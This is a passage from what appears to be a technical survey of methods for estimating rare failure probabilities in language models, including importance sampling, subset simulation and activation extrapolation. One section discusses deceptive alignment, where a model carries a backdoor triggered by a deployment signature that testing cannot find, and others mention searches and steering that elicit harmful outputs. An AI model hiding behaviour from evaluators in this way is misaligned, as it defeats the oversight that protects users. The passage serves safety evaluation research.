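Bloom's frequencies are rates over the scenarios it generates, so they depend on how it chooses those scenarios. *BLOOM-WILT* adds a stronger search to the same pipeline, which raises the measured average presence of self-harm encouragement in a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 51% to 100% with no change to the model's weights. Neither figure is the chance that an ordinary user gets such an answer, which could be thousands of times lower.

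Anthropic gives a similar warning about the frequencies from one of its automated audits. Its researchers were looking for interesting failures, and the scenarios often contained details tailored to the models they were working with at the time. A lower rate on another model may only mean that the search missed the setup that would trigger the behaviour there. Frequencies from a search are still useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same fixed scenarios, as long as nobody tuned them to one of the versions.

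A found failure proves that the overall probability $P$ is above zero. If a prompt $x$ makes up a share $D(x)$ of the input distribution, then $P \ge D(x)\,p(x)$. For a prompt of 20 tokens that each had a one-in-20 chance of coming next, $D(x)$ is about $10^{-26}$, so the bound is too small to be useful. A category of prompts gives a much more useful bound. Suppose one real query in 100,000 falls into the category and 30% of the answers to those queries are failures. The category alone then contributes 3 in a million to $P$, or 30 failures a day at 10 million uses a day. A developer could estimate the category's share of queries by running a classifier over past traffic. They would need fresh queries to estimate its failure rate, because the category that scored highest in a search did so partly by luck.

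A failed search does not bound $P$ from above. The $3/n$ bound relies on $n$ independent draws from the input distribution, and the prompts in a search are neither independent nor drawn from it. Ten thousand unsuccessful prompts in English reveal little about a harmful behaviour that occurs only in Welsh. A failed search would be good evidence of safety if the tester knew that the search usually succeeds on models that have the behaviour. Researchers build test models with planted behaviours partly to measure how often a search succeeds.

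### Importance sampling

A search can give an estimate of $P$ if it draws prompts at random from a distribution whose probabilities the tester can compute. Let $D(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ in the input distribution and $Q(x)$ its probability in the search distribution. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the model shows the target behaviour on $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying and dividing by $Q(x)$ gives

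$$P = \sum_x D(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over draws from $Q$. The tester therefore draws $n$ prompts from $Q$, runs the model on each, and computes

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,f(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The *weight* $w$ corrects for the search's oversampling of failing prompts. Suppose half the prompts drawn from $Q$ fail, and those prompts have an average weight of two in a million. The estimated failure probability is then $0.5 \times 0.000002$, or one in a million.

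If all the failing prompts have that same weight, each draw adds either 0 or two in a million to the sum, with equal probability. The standard deviation of one draw then equals the mean, so the relative error after $n$ draws is $1/\sqrt{n}$. A hundred draws give a relative error of 10%. Direct sampling would need 100 million runs for the same precision.

The ideal search distribution is the input distribution restricted to the failing prompts. Every draw would then fail and have a weight of exactly $P$, so one draw would be enough to determine $P$. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing which prompts fail and what $P$ is, so practical methods try to approximate it.

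The estimate can be far too low if $Q$ almost never produces some kind of failure. Suppose that, besides the failures in the example, there is a second kind whose total probability is 4 in a million, but which $Q$ produces with a probability of only one in a billion. The true $P$ is then 5 in a million. A hundred draws will almost certainly contain no failure of the second kind, so the estimate will be near one in a million, with a measured error of about 10%. The tester computes that error from the same draws, so it doesn't reflect the missing four fifths of the probability. Repeating the run with new random numbers gives nearly the same answer, which makes the estimate look more reliable than it is.

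Textbooks call the estimator unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many runs. In this example, the average is right only because of rare, impossibly high estimates. About once in ten million runs, a failure of the second kind appears with a weight of around 4,000, giving an estimated probability of 40. If $Q$ gives the second kind no probability, even the average is wrong. Kim and colleagues formally require that $Q(x)$ be above zero for every prompt $x$ that can occur and produce a failure.

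They guard against extreme weights by drawing a fixed share $\lambda$ of the prompts from the input distribution, a standard technique called defensive sampling. No weight can then exceed $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a failure of the second kind has a weight of at most 10 instead of 4,000. But it still occurs only about once in 2.5 million draws, so the typical estimate stays too low. If none of $n$ draws from this mixture fails, the 95% upper bound on $P$ is $3/(\lambda n)$, the same as from $\lambda n$ direct samples with no failures.

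### Two search distributions built from gradients

In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on the small models for which they had near-exact probabilities from billions of runs. The target behaviour was the model giving one particular token the highest next-token logit. They used eight input distributions, each drawing the tokens of a short prompt independently from a fixed list. Some lists contained Spanish or English words, and others contained hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code. For nearly every combination of distribution and model, they picked 256 rare target tokens. They chose the details of their methods using four of the distributions before trying the other four, and the results were similar for both groups.

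Their simpler method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), keeps the tokens independent but makes helpful ones more common. The gradient of the target token's logit with respect to the input approximates how much that logit would rise if a given token stood at a given position. Averaged over many prompts, this becomes a score $s_i(v)$ for token $v$ at position $i$, and the new probability of the token is

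$$Q_i(v) \propto D_i(v)\, e^{s_i(v)/T}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the method favours high scores. At $T = 1$, if one token scores 3 points above another, the method multiplies its frequency relative to the other by about 20, and the weights later divide out that factor.

Because the scores and the prompts depend on each other, the method works in rounds. It starts with all scores at zero, draws 256 prompts, measures their gradients, updates a running average of the scores and draws again. After 256 rounds it has used the budget of 65,536 model calls. Each round gives an importance-sampling estimate, and the final result is the average of these estimates.

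Because ITGIS scores each token on its own, it cannot favour a combination. Suppose the target token's logit is high only when the last two tokens match. No single token helps on average, and ITGIS has nothing to learn from. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole prompt instead, by the target token's logit $z_t(x)$:

$$Q(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, D(x)\, e^{z_t(x)/T}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, because that would require the logit for every possible prompt. MHIS takes a random walk through the prompts instead. At each step it picks one position, uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token, and moves to the new prompt $x'$ with probability $\min(1, r)$, where

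$$r = \frac{Q(x')\,\phi(x \mid x')}{Q(x)\,\phi(x' \mid x)}$$

and $\phi(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ from $x$. The unknown $Z$ cancels. The $\phi$ terms correct for the fact that the gradient makes some moves more likely than their reverse. In the long run, the walk visits every prompt in proportion to $Q(x)$. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks in parallel and discarded the first third of each, during which a walk still depends on where it began.

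The weight of a visited prompt is $D(x)/Q(x) = Z e^{-z_t(x)/T}$, so the tester does need $Z$ in the end. Wu and Hilton estimate it from the same visited prompts, and substituting their estimate gives a simple formula:

$$\hat P = \frac{\sum_j e^{-z_t(x_j)/T} f(x_j)}{\sum_j e^{-z_t(x_j)/T}}$$

This is a weighted share of failures among the visited prompts. (The last line of Wu and Hilton's pseudocode inverts the weight, but the formula in the text is right.) The estimate can also be too high, the opposite of the error caused by missing regions. If a walk visits only failing prompts, the share is 1 whatever the true probability, so the walk must also pass through prompts that don't produce the target. Wu and Hilton found that how they estimated $Z$ mattered little in practice and that most of the error came from other sources.

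### How close the estimates came

Wu and Hilton report the average squared error in the natural logarithm of the probability. Taking the square root and exponentiating gives a typical error factor, where 5 means an estimate five times too high or too low. The last column shows the result of using the best single guess for every token in a distribution. This stands in for direct sampling because direct sampling nearly always returns zero here.

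| Model | ITGIS | MHIS | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 4.4 | 6.1 | 13 |
| 2 layers | 6.0 | 5.9 | 14 |
| 4 layers | 7.5 | 5.3 | 14 |

ITGIS gets worse as the models grow, and Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. The results on one of their distributions fit that explanation well. Its prompts pair letters with words, as in "A for American", and end with a letter whose word is missing. A model that looks up the matching pair is responding to a combination of tokens. On these prompts, MHIS was typically off by a factor of 2.7 in the four-layer model, while ITGIS was off by a factor of 8.5, barely better than the constant guess. In the one-layer model, ITGIS was more accurate than MHIS. On Spanish words, ITGIS was still more accurate in the four-layer model.

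These factors make the methods look better than they would in practice. Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates before scoring them, using a formula, $ax^c + b$, whose three constants they fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens in the same distribution. The constant $b$ replaces estimates of zero with a small positive number. A tester who needs importance sampling because direct sampling is infeasible doesn't have these true values, and would have to accept raw estimates of zero or calibrate on more common outputs. Wu and Hilton did choose the temperatures using more common outputs, with probabilities up to one in 1,000.

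Cao, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, tried to reduce the computation MHIS needs. Each step of the walk needs a full pass through the model, even if the walk then rejects the proposal. They added a quick gradient-based test that discards poor proposals before that pass. On the one-layer model, this cut the running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy.

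On GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, both versions of MHIS missed the true values by a wide margin, and their estimates tended to be too low. Cao and colleagues suspect that, with 65,536 calls and a probability near one in a billion, the walk rarely reached the prompts that produce the target. If so, the missing-region problem occurred in a model that is tiny by present standards.

### Why realistic prompts are harder

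Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the tester can compute the weights. An investigator model seems a good candidate because it is a language model, so the tester can compute the exact probability $Q(x)$ of every prompt it writes. But no formula gives $D(x)$, the probability that a real user types a particular message. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to define the input distribution. The estimate is then relevant to real use only to the extent that this model imitates users well.

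Long prompts cause a second problem for methods that draw whole prompts independently from $Q$. The logarithm of the weight is a sum with one term per token, so its variance grows with the length of the prompt. If the logarithm is roughly normal with variance $\sigma^2$ among failing prompts, the number of failing draws needed for a given precision is proportional to $e^{\sigma^2}$. If each token adds 0.1 to the variance, this factor is about 20 for a 30-token prompt and about 500 million for a 200-token prompt.

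MHIS largely avoids this because its weights depend on the prompt only through one logit. However, its walk has to find the failing prompts one token at a time, and a longer prompt gives it more places to get stuck. Two later methods handle long prompts by describing each one with a modest set of numbers or choices and searching over those.

### Learning which details cause failures

Kim and colleagues generate their arithmetic problems from templates, so a prompt is just a handful of choices, each from a short list, and the input distribution gives every combination the same probability. Their search distribution comes from the cross-entropy method, developed in the 1990s for estimating rare events:

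1. Draw a batch of problems, at first with every value equally likely, and run the model on them.
2. Keep the problems the model got wrong, each with its importance weight.
3. For each variable, move the search probabilities toward the weighted frequencies among the kept problems.
4. Repeat for several rounds, then use the final distribution, mixed with the original one, for importance sampling.

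If most failures share one value of one variable, the method soon draws that value most of the time. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 81% of the failures on one template occurred when an area was 35, and the model repeatedly got $35 \times 43$ wrong. On this template, direct sampling needed 156 times as many model runs as importance sampling for an equally precise estimate.

That was the largest gain. Gains depended on how concentrated the failures were. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another template, the gain was 3.7-fold when each answer was a majority vote of 4 attempts and 16.4-fold when it was a vote of 16, which filters out more one-off errors.

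Each template has few enough versions that Kim and colleagues could run all of them and check the estimates against the true failure rate. They simulated repeated tests with stored answers because generating new answers each time would have taken too much compute. The method distinguished models that looked the same on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%.

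The "five nines" in the paper's title stand for 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000, but the paper's estimated failure rates were mostly between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. This is partly because the first round starts from ordinary random draws. If a batch contains no failure, the search distribution doesn't change, so the next batch is no more likely to contain one. The paper left out combinations of model and template with too few failures for a reliable estimate. For a harmful behaviour, a tester would also have to guess which features to turn into variables, such as the language of the request or the user's stated profession, because the search can't find a cause that the template leaves out.

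### Climbing toward the failure in stages

Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in structural engineering in 2001, does not need a failure at the start. It needs a graded measure of severity. A bridge that sways a little has not collapsed, but it is closer to collapse than one that stands still. The method splits one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. If $F_1$ is a mild event, $F_2$ a more severe one inside it, and so on up to the target $F_m$, then

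$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

Four steps with a probability of 0.1 each have a combined probability of one in 10,000, and each is common enough to measure with about a thousand samples.

Eshra and colleagues apply this to language models in a method they call RareTrap. It builds each prompt from a list of 200 random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution. A fixed formula turns the list into 40 points in the embedding space of a second model, the surrogate, where every token in the vocabulary has a position. The token nearest to each point goes into the prompt. A small change to the 200 numbers tends to leave much of the prompt unchanged, so the method can move gradually from one prompt to another.

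RareTrap first runs the model on 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe answers. The severity of the mildest of these 100 answers becomes the threshold for the next stage. A random walk like the one in MHIS then takes nine steps from each of the 100 prompts. Each step proposes small changes to the 200 numbers, in a way that preserves their original distribution, and the walk stays where it was if the new answer falls below the threshold. This takes 900 new model calls and gives 1,000 prompts again, all with answers at or above the threshold. The process repeats until the threshold reaches the target.

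Eshra and colleagues estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, writes an answer of at least 6,000 tokens:

| Stage | Length to reach | Share that reached it | New model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 492 tokens | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,022 tokens | 0.1 | 900 |
| 3 | 2,243 tokens | 0.1 | 900 |
| 4 | 6,000 tokens | 0.233 | 900 |

The product is $0.1^3 \times 0.233 = 0.000233$, or about one prompt in 4,300, and estimating it took 3,700 calls. The same number of direct samples would contain 0.9 such answers on average, and often none. If the samples within each stage were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, and direct sampling would need about 140,000 runs to match it. The samples are not independent, because each walk moves in small steps, so the real error is larger and the method reduces the number of runs by less than these figures suggest.

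With high reasoning effort and a threshold of 20,000 tokens, the estimate for Sonnet was 0.000335. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its highest effort, passed 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of the prompts. In nearly all of those cases, it used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts to Sonnet, so Sonnet's figures reflect both the model and the filter.

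Eshra and colleagues measured over-long answers on all their models and extreme repetition on the open-weight ones. Both behaviours waste computing resources, but neither is harmful in the way a dangerous instruction is. They checked the method against direct sampling in four settings, with five runs each, and its average estimates fell within direct sampling's 95% intervals. The events in these checks were more common, and Eshra and colleagues make no claim about the method's accuracy for much rarer ones.

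Swapping the surrogate changes the input distribution, and Eshra and colleagues found that this changed their estimates by up to a hundredfold. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B, the share of over-long answers was 54.5% when the prompts came from the model's own vocabulary and 0.93% when they came from a small Qwen model's vocabulary.

The climb can also stall, as it did in one run on Qwen3-14B with lists of 100 numbers, where two stages in a row had the same threshold of 275 tokens. Eshra and colleagues give no estimate for that setting. They acknowledge that ties, where many answers have the same severity, can bias the result.

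Applying the method to a harmful behaviour would require a severity score that rises before the behaviour appears. Answer length has this property, because an answer of 2,000 tokens is partway to one of 6,000. If a judge only marks answers as harmful or harmless, the walk has no intermediate scores to guide it. A finer score, such as the probability of a fixed harmful sentence, would help if near misses lead to real failures. If a trigger phrase switches the model straight from an ordinary answer to a harmful one, prompts that almost contain the phrase score no higher than any others, and the first stage discards most of them.

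## Estimating from activations without finding a failing input

It may be possible to estimate the probability of a behaviour even when a search never finds an example of it. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a string of 256 bits computed by scrambling the input. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. But the outputs look random and there are $2^{256}$ of them, so a sensible estimate of the probability of any one output is about one in $10^{77}$.

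That number is an informed guess, not a measurement. If the input distribution contains only $10^{30}$ prompts, at most $10^{30}$ different outputs can occur, so nearly every possible output has a true probability of exactly zero. One in $10^{77}$ is the average over all possible outputs, the best estimate for someone who can't work out which ones occur.

### A model that waits for deployment

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. They were motivated partly by concern about *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a model behaves well in training and testing but misbehaves when its input contains signs of deployment. If the sign is something a tester cannot produce, such as a digital signature made with a secret key, no search over prompts will find the misbehaviour.

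Wu and Hilton propose estimating the probability of a catastrophic action on an input distribution wide enough to give every prompt that could occur in deployment a nonzero probability. A distribution that wide also contains a lot of gibberish, on which a harmless model might do something odd. They therefore note that catastrophe has to be defined so strictly that no model could meet the definition by accident.

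They also want a new way to train models. A developer who can compute an estimate of the failure probability can adjust the weights to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to *adversarial training*, the existing practice of finding failing prompts and training on them. Training to lower an estimate that needs no failing prompts could reduce failures that adversarial training never finds. The estimate would have to be good, though, because training could otherwise exploit its errors and lower it without lowering the actual probability.

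### Recombining activations

Wu and Hilton's *activation extrapolation* fits a distribution to the activations or logits on ordinary prompts, then calculates how often that distribution would produce the target behaviour. Wu and Hilton tested it on the same small models and rare tokens as their importance samplers, ITGIS and MHIS.

Their main method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the last activation before the logits. In these models, it is a vector $v$ of 512 numbers, and multiplying it by a fixed matrix gives the logit of every token. The target token therefore wins whenever $v$ lies in a certain region $S$ of the 512-dimensional space. The method has five steps:

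1. Run the model on $n$ random prompts and record the activations $v^{(1)}, \dots, v^{(n)}$.
2. *Whiten* them. With $\mu$ as their mean, $\Sigma$ as their covariance matrix and $A$ as any matrix for which $AA^\top = \Sigma$, compute $u = A^{-1}(v - \mu)$. The new coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, and no two of them are correlated.
3. Choose a direction $d$ (a vector of length 1) that points from the origin to the nearest whitened activation that produces the target.
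4. Split each $u$ into the part along that direction, $a = d\,d^\top u$, and the remainder, $b = u - a$.
5. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, and report the share of combinations that produce the target:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\bigl\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \in S\bigr\}$$

With the budget of 65,536 model calls, the last step covers about 4.3 billion synthetic activations. For a fixed $b$, the values of $a$ that produce the target form a single interval. A computer can therefore sort the $a$ values once and then, for each $b$, look up how many fall inside its interval, instead of checking every activation.

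The gain comes from combinations that the sample doesn't contain. Suppose the parts $a$ and $b$ are independent, and the target appears only when both take values that each occur once in 10,000 prompts. Among 65,536 activations, about 6.6 have such an $a$ and about 6.6 have such a $b$, but probably none has both. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives about 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 43 produce the target, so the estimate is the correct one in 100 million.

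The gain depends on how evenly the two parts influence the target. Wu and Hilton calculate the gain for two independent, normally distributed parts. For a probability of one in 100 million, QLD needs on the order of 10,000 samples if both parts matter equally, 28,000 if one matters twice as much as the other, and 100 million if only one matters, which is no better than direct sampling. Since $a$ covers one dimension and $b$ the other 511, $b$ would usually have nearly all the influence if the direction were chosen at random. The method therefore picks a direction that strongly influences the target.

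### Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other

Step 5 treats $a$ and $b$ as independent, although whitening only makes them uncorrelated. This follows the presumption of independence, which is to treat quantities as independent until there is a reason to do otherwise. Wu and Hilton take the idea from *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022) by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu.

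As an example of what can go wrong, suppose $a$ and $b$ are single numbers that are usually 0 and occasionally $+10$ or $-10$, with random signs. The target appears when $a + b$ exceeds 15, which happens only when both are $+10$.

| How the large values occur | True probability | QLD estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Together, on 1 prompt in 100 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Never together: each part alone on 1 prompt in 100 | 0 | 1 in 40,000 |

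In both rows, $a$ and $b$ have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation. The correlation is zero in the first row because the random signs cancel out, and in the second because at least one of the two numbers is 0 on every prompt. Each number is $+10$ on one prompt in 200, so QLD multiplies 1/200 by 1/200 in both rows. The estimate is a hundred times too low in the first row, and in the second it is positive for an event that never happens.

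More samples can't eliminate QLD's error, because its estimate converges to the wrong value. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD far more than its normal budget, its accuracy improved and then levelled off below that of the importance samplers. They concluded that the independence assumption limited its accuracy.

Wu and Hilton also tried a simpler baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD). It records the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit on each prompt, fits a normal distribution to the gaps, and calculates the probability that the gap reaches zero. If the average gap is −12 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is six standard deviations above the average, which gives a probability of about one in a billion. The normal distribution is at best an approximation, because the true gap is exactly zero whenever the target has the highest logit and can never be positive. In practice,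 they used a formula with the shape of a normal tail and four constants fitted to the true probabilities.

### The ranking in 2024

To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton scored each estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ with a version of the Itakura–Saito divergence:

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

A perfect estimate scores 0. If the true probability is $10^{-7}$, an estimate of $10^{-8}$ scores $10 - 2.3 - 1 = 6.7$, while an estimate of $10^{-6}$ scores $0.1 + 2.3 - 1 = 1.4$. An underestimate therefore scores worse than an overestimate by the same factor. A tenfold error in a given direction gets the same score however rare the behaviour is. The scoring rule is also *proper*, which means that an unsure forecaster does best by reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. Someone who thinks $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-8}$ equally likely should report about $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

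The table gives the average score over the eight input distributions, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Both importance samplers were more accurate than both activation methods at every size, and GLD was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. Based on squared error in the logarithm, QLD's estimates were typically off by a factor of 7 to 9 and GLD's by a factor of 11 to 12.

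Scores varied a lot between tests. On Spanish words in the one-layer model, QLD had the best score of the four methods. On the prompts that pair letters with words in the four-layer model, it scored 2.39, close to the constant guess's 2.50. QLD also used much less compute than the equal budgets suggest, because it used the same 65,536 activations for all 256 target tokens in a test, whereas the importance samplers needed new samples for each token.

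### The ranking without calibration

Wu and Hilton calibrated the estimates against true probabilities before computing these scores, because their scoring rule is infinite for an estimate of zero. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison with raw estimates and a new scoring rule that stays finite at zero. They also fixed a bug in the public QLD code's routine for finding the direction $d$, which improved QLD's results.

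Their rule has a setting, $\alpha$, that controls how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At $\alpha = 2$, it is the rule from 2024 with a small shift that keeps it finite. At $\alpha = 1.5$, it is approximately symmetric, and leaving out the small shift, an error by a factor of $m$ in either direction costs

$$2\left(\sqrt{m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} - 2\right)$$

This penalty is about 3 for a tenfold error and 59 for a thousandfold error. With the shift Parulekar and Liu used, an estimate of zero for a true probability of $10^{-7}$ has a penalty of about 330. The table gives the average penalties at $\alpha = 1.5$, including those for their own method, GA-AMLS.

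| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |

QLD now scores well ahead of both importance samplers, reversing Wu and Hilton's 2024 ranking. The main reason is that the importance samplers often found no failing prompt for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Their exact scores depend on the size of the shift, which determines how heavily a zero is penalised. The 2024 ranking still applies to a tester who can calibrate the estimates, but the new one better reflects the situation in which someone would need these methods.

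None of the raw estimates is very good. QLD's average loss of 67 is what it would be if every estimate were about 1,300 times too high. Large errors dominate the average, so most estimates were better than that.

### Climbing through activation space

Parulekar and Liu trace QLD's errors to the independence assumption. Language model activations have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, and a few dimensions have far larger values than the rest. The parts can therefore remain dependent even after whitening. In their tests, this dependence led mainly to overestimates, which were largest for the rarest tokens. The second row of the example above is also an overestimate.

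Their alternative, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), approaches the target in stages, like subset simulation, but searches over activations rather than over prompts as RareTrap does. It scores each activation by the target's logit minus the highest other logit. The method starts with 2,000 whitened activations from ordinary prompts. At each stage it keeps the 40% with the highest scores, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy in a 900-step random walk, rejecting any step that would put the score below the current threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage. Reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 stages.

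The random walk needs an estimate of how common each activation is, or it would drift to activations that no prompt produces. GA-AMLS uses a fitted distribution for this, in which each whitened coordinate follows a Student-t curve, which has heavier tails than a normal curve. The method still assumes that the coordinates are independent of each other. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this, and argue that the assumption is now explicit and easier to replace.

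The choice of distribution matters a lot in hard cases. One test used 12 target tokens on prompts of hexadecimal characters in the two-layer model. With normal tails, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. With the default tails, only one was. None were that low with even heavier tails, or with a distribution in which all coordinates take extreme values together. The choice made little difference on two other input distributions.

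GA-AMLS had the lowest average cost at $\alpha = 1.5$, although it nearly tied with QLD in the two-layer model. Some of its lead may come from noise in the reference values for the rarest tokens. When Parulekar and Liu dropped tokens that appeared fewer than 20 or 50 times, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD at every model size, and its advantage was mostly on the rarest tokens that remained. GA-AMLS also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target.

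At $\alpha = 2$, where underestimates are penalized much more heavily, QLD did better, with an average penalty of 7.9 in the one-layer model compared with 670 for GA-AMLS. Parulekar and Liu suggest that it may be reasonable to prefer a method that errs on the high side when auditing for catastrophic risks. But QLD does not always do so. On hexadecimal prompts in the two-layer model, its average penalty was about 14,600. The penalty for an overestimate in this test could not exceed about 20, so QLD must have badly underestimated at least some of those tokens.

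### What the last activation leaves out

Both methods can also count an activation toward the estimate even if no input makes the model's earlier layers produce that combination of 512 numbers. Parulekar and Liu call this gap between activations and real inputs a fundamental limitation of activation-space methods.

The opposite error matters more for a model that misbehaves only once deployed. QLD and GA-AMLS use only the activations on sampled prompts and the final step from activation to logits. Suppose two models share that final step and have identical activations on every sampled prompt, but one has a backdoor triggered by a secret signature. Each method then gives the same estimate for the two models. Telling them apart requires information from the weights of the earlier layers, where the backdoor is.

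In later work, ARC tries to use those weights. Parulekar and Liu describe one such paper, *Estimating the Expected Output of Wide Random MLPs More Efficiently Than Sampling* (2026), by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and colleagues including Hilton and Christiano. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple kind of neural network. The method starts from a mathematical description of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any sample inputs through the network. It describes the distributions using *cumulants*, a series of numbers that starts with the mean and variance and continues with finer features of a distribution's shape. The method can be more accurate than sampling, including for rare events in which an output passes a high threshold.

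These results are for networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. In a wide network with random weights, many small independent effects tend to average out, which makes the calculation manageable. Extending the method to trained language models is much harder because training creates structure in the weights, and a hidden switch would be part of that structure.

### From one token to whole answers

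All the language model experiments with QLD and GA-AMLS concern a single next token under greedy decoding. They use models of up to four layers and prompts whose tokens were drawn independently. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one specific token could filter it out. The behaviours that matter involve long answers or sequences of actions. Parulekar and Liu say nobody has tested whether their results hold at the scale of modern models.

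QLD does not extend to long answers in any obvious way. It works because one activation decides one token, so a single region $S$ describes the target. A harmful answer of 100 tokens depends on 100 activations, each computed from the tokens before it. Wu and Hilton suggest formalising such a behaviour by passing the answer to a second model, asking whether it contains, say, buggy code, and checking whether the reply ends in "YES". This reduces a long behaviour to a single token. But QLD would then extrapolate from the second model's activations on mostly harmless answers, and the estimate would depend on how those activations change for answers unlike any in the sample.

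Eshra and colleagues mention another approach, learned representations that isolate rare events, and give Parulekar and Liu's paper as an example. Their other two examples are *SCARCE* (2026) by Yingjie Wang, Yi Dong and colleagues, which characterises rare events through embeddings, and *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (2026) by Zixuan Liu, Fangzheng Wu and colleagues. GA-AMLS doesn't match this description well, because it learns no new representation and only fits a distribution to activations that the model already computes.

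Activations can also guide the sampling of whole answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many answers to a fixed prompt and pause them at set points. At each pause, they group the partial answers by the model's internal activations, which carry some information about whether the finished answer will be harmful. They copy partial answers in sparse groups, drop some in crowded ones, and adjust the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

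Suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them fall into a promising group. If each group gets 50 places, the two promising answers become 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. If there are no further pauses and five of those copies end in a harmful answer, while none from the other group do, the estimate is $5 \times 0.0004 = 0.002$.

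Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the partial answers are grouped. If the activations are uninformative, the estimate becomes noisier but not biased, whereas a false independence assumption in QLD biases the result. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on several safety-related tasks, with both small and large models. However, the method counts only harmful answers that the model writes, so the estimate is zero if none of the finished answers is harmful.

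## Sampling from a deliberately worse version of the model

Testers who sample only from the original model, as Liu and colleagues do, still need it to write a harmful answer. Other researchers make a second version of the model, a *variant*, that shows the target behaviour often. They sample answers from the variant and calculate how often the original would give them. The prompt stays fixed, so the result is the elicitation probability $p(x)$ for one prompt, not a failure rate over an input distribution.

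The correction is importance sampling, applied to answers instead of prompts. If the original model answers prompt $x$ with $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ and the variant does so with probability $q(y \mid x)$, the estimate from $n$ of the variant's answers is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, f(y_i)$$

Here $f(y)$ is 1 if the answer shows the target behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Both probabilities are easy to compute by running each model once over the finished answer, unlike the probability of a real user's prompt. But the tester needs access to the token probabilities, which outside users of a commercial model usually lack.

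### A small example

Suppose only two possible answers to a prompt are harmful:

| Answer | Probability in the original | Probability in the variant | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00009 | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.00005 |

The true elicitation probability is 0.0001. Among 100 answers from the variant, about 30 are A and 20 are B, so the estimate is

$$\frac{30 \times 0.0003 + 20 \times 0.00005}{100} = 0.0001$$

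The standard error is about 13% of the true value. Direct sampling would need about 570,000 answers to get the same precision.

### Steering the model and correcting for it

Angell and colleagues make the variant by *activation steering*, which shifts a model's activations along a direction associated with a trait and leaves its weights unchanged. For harmful requests, the trait is refusal. They also test sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts).

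Stronger steering produces more failures, but it makes the variant's answers less like the original's, which makes the estimate noisier. Angell and colleagues use two adjustments to keep the models close. One is mixing, which applies defensive sampling token by token by averaging the two models' probabilities for each next token. If the original's share of the average is $\alpha$, the limit of $1/\alpha$ applies only to each token's ratio $\pi/q$, not to the ratio for the whole answer. The token ratios multiply, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the limit for a 100-token answer is $2^{100}$.

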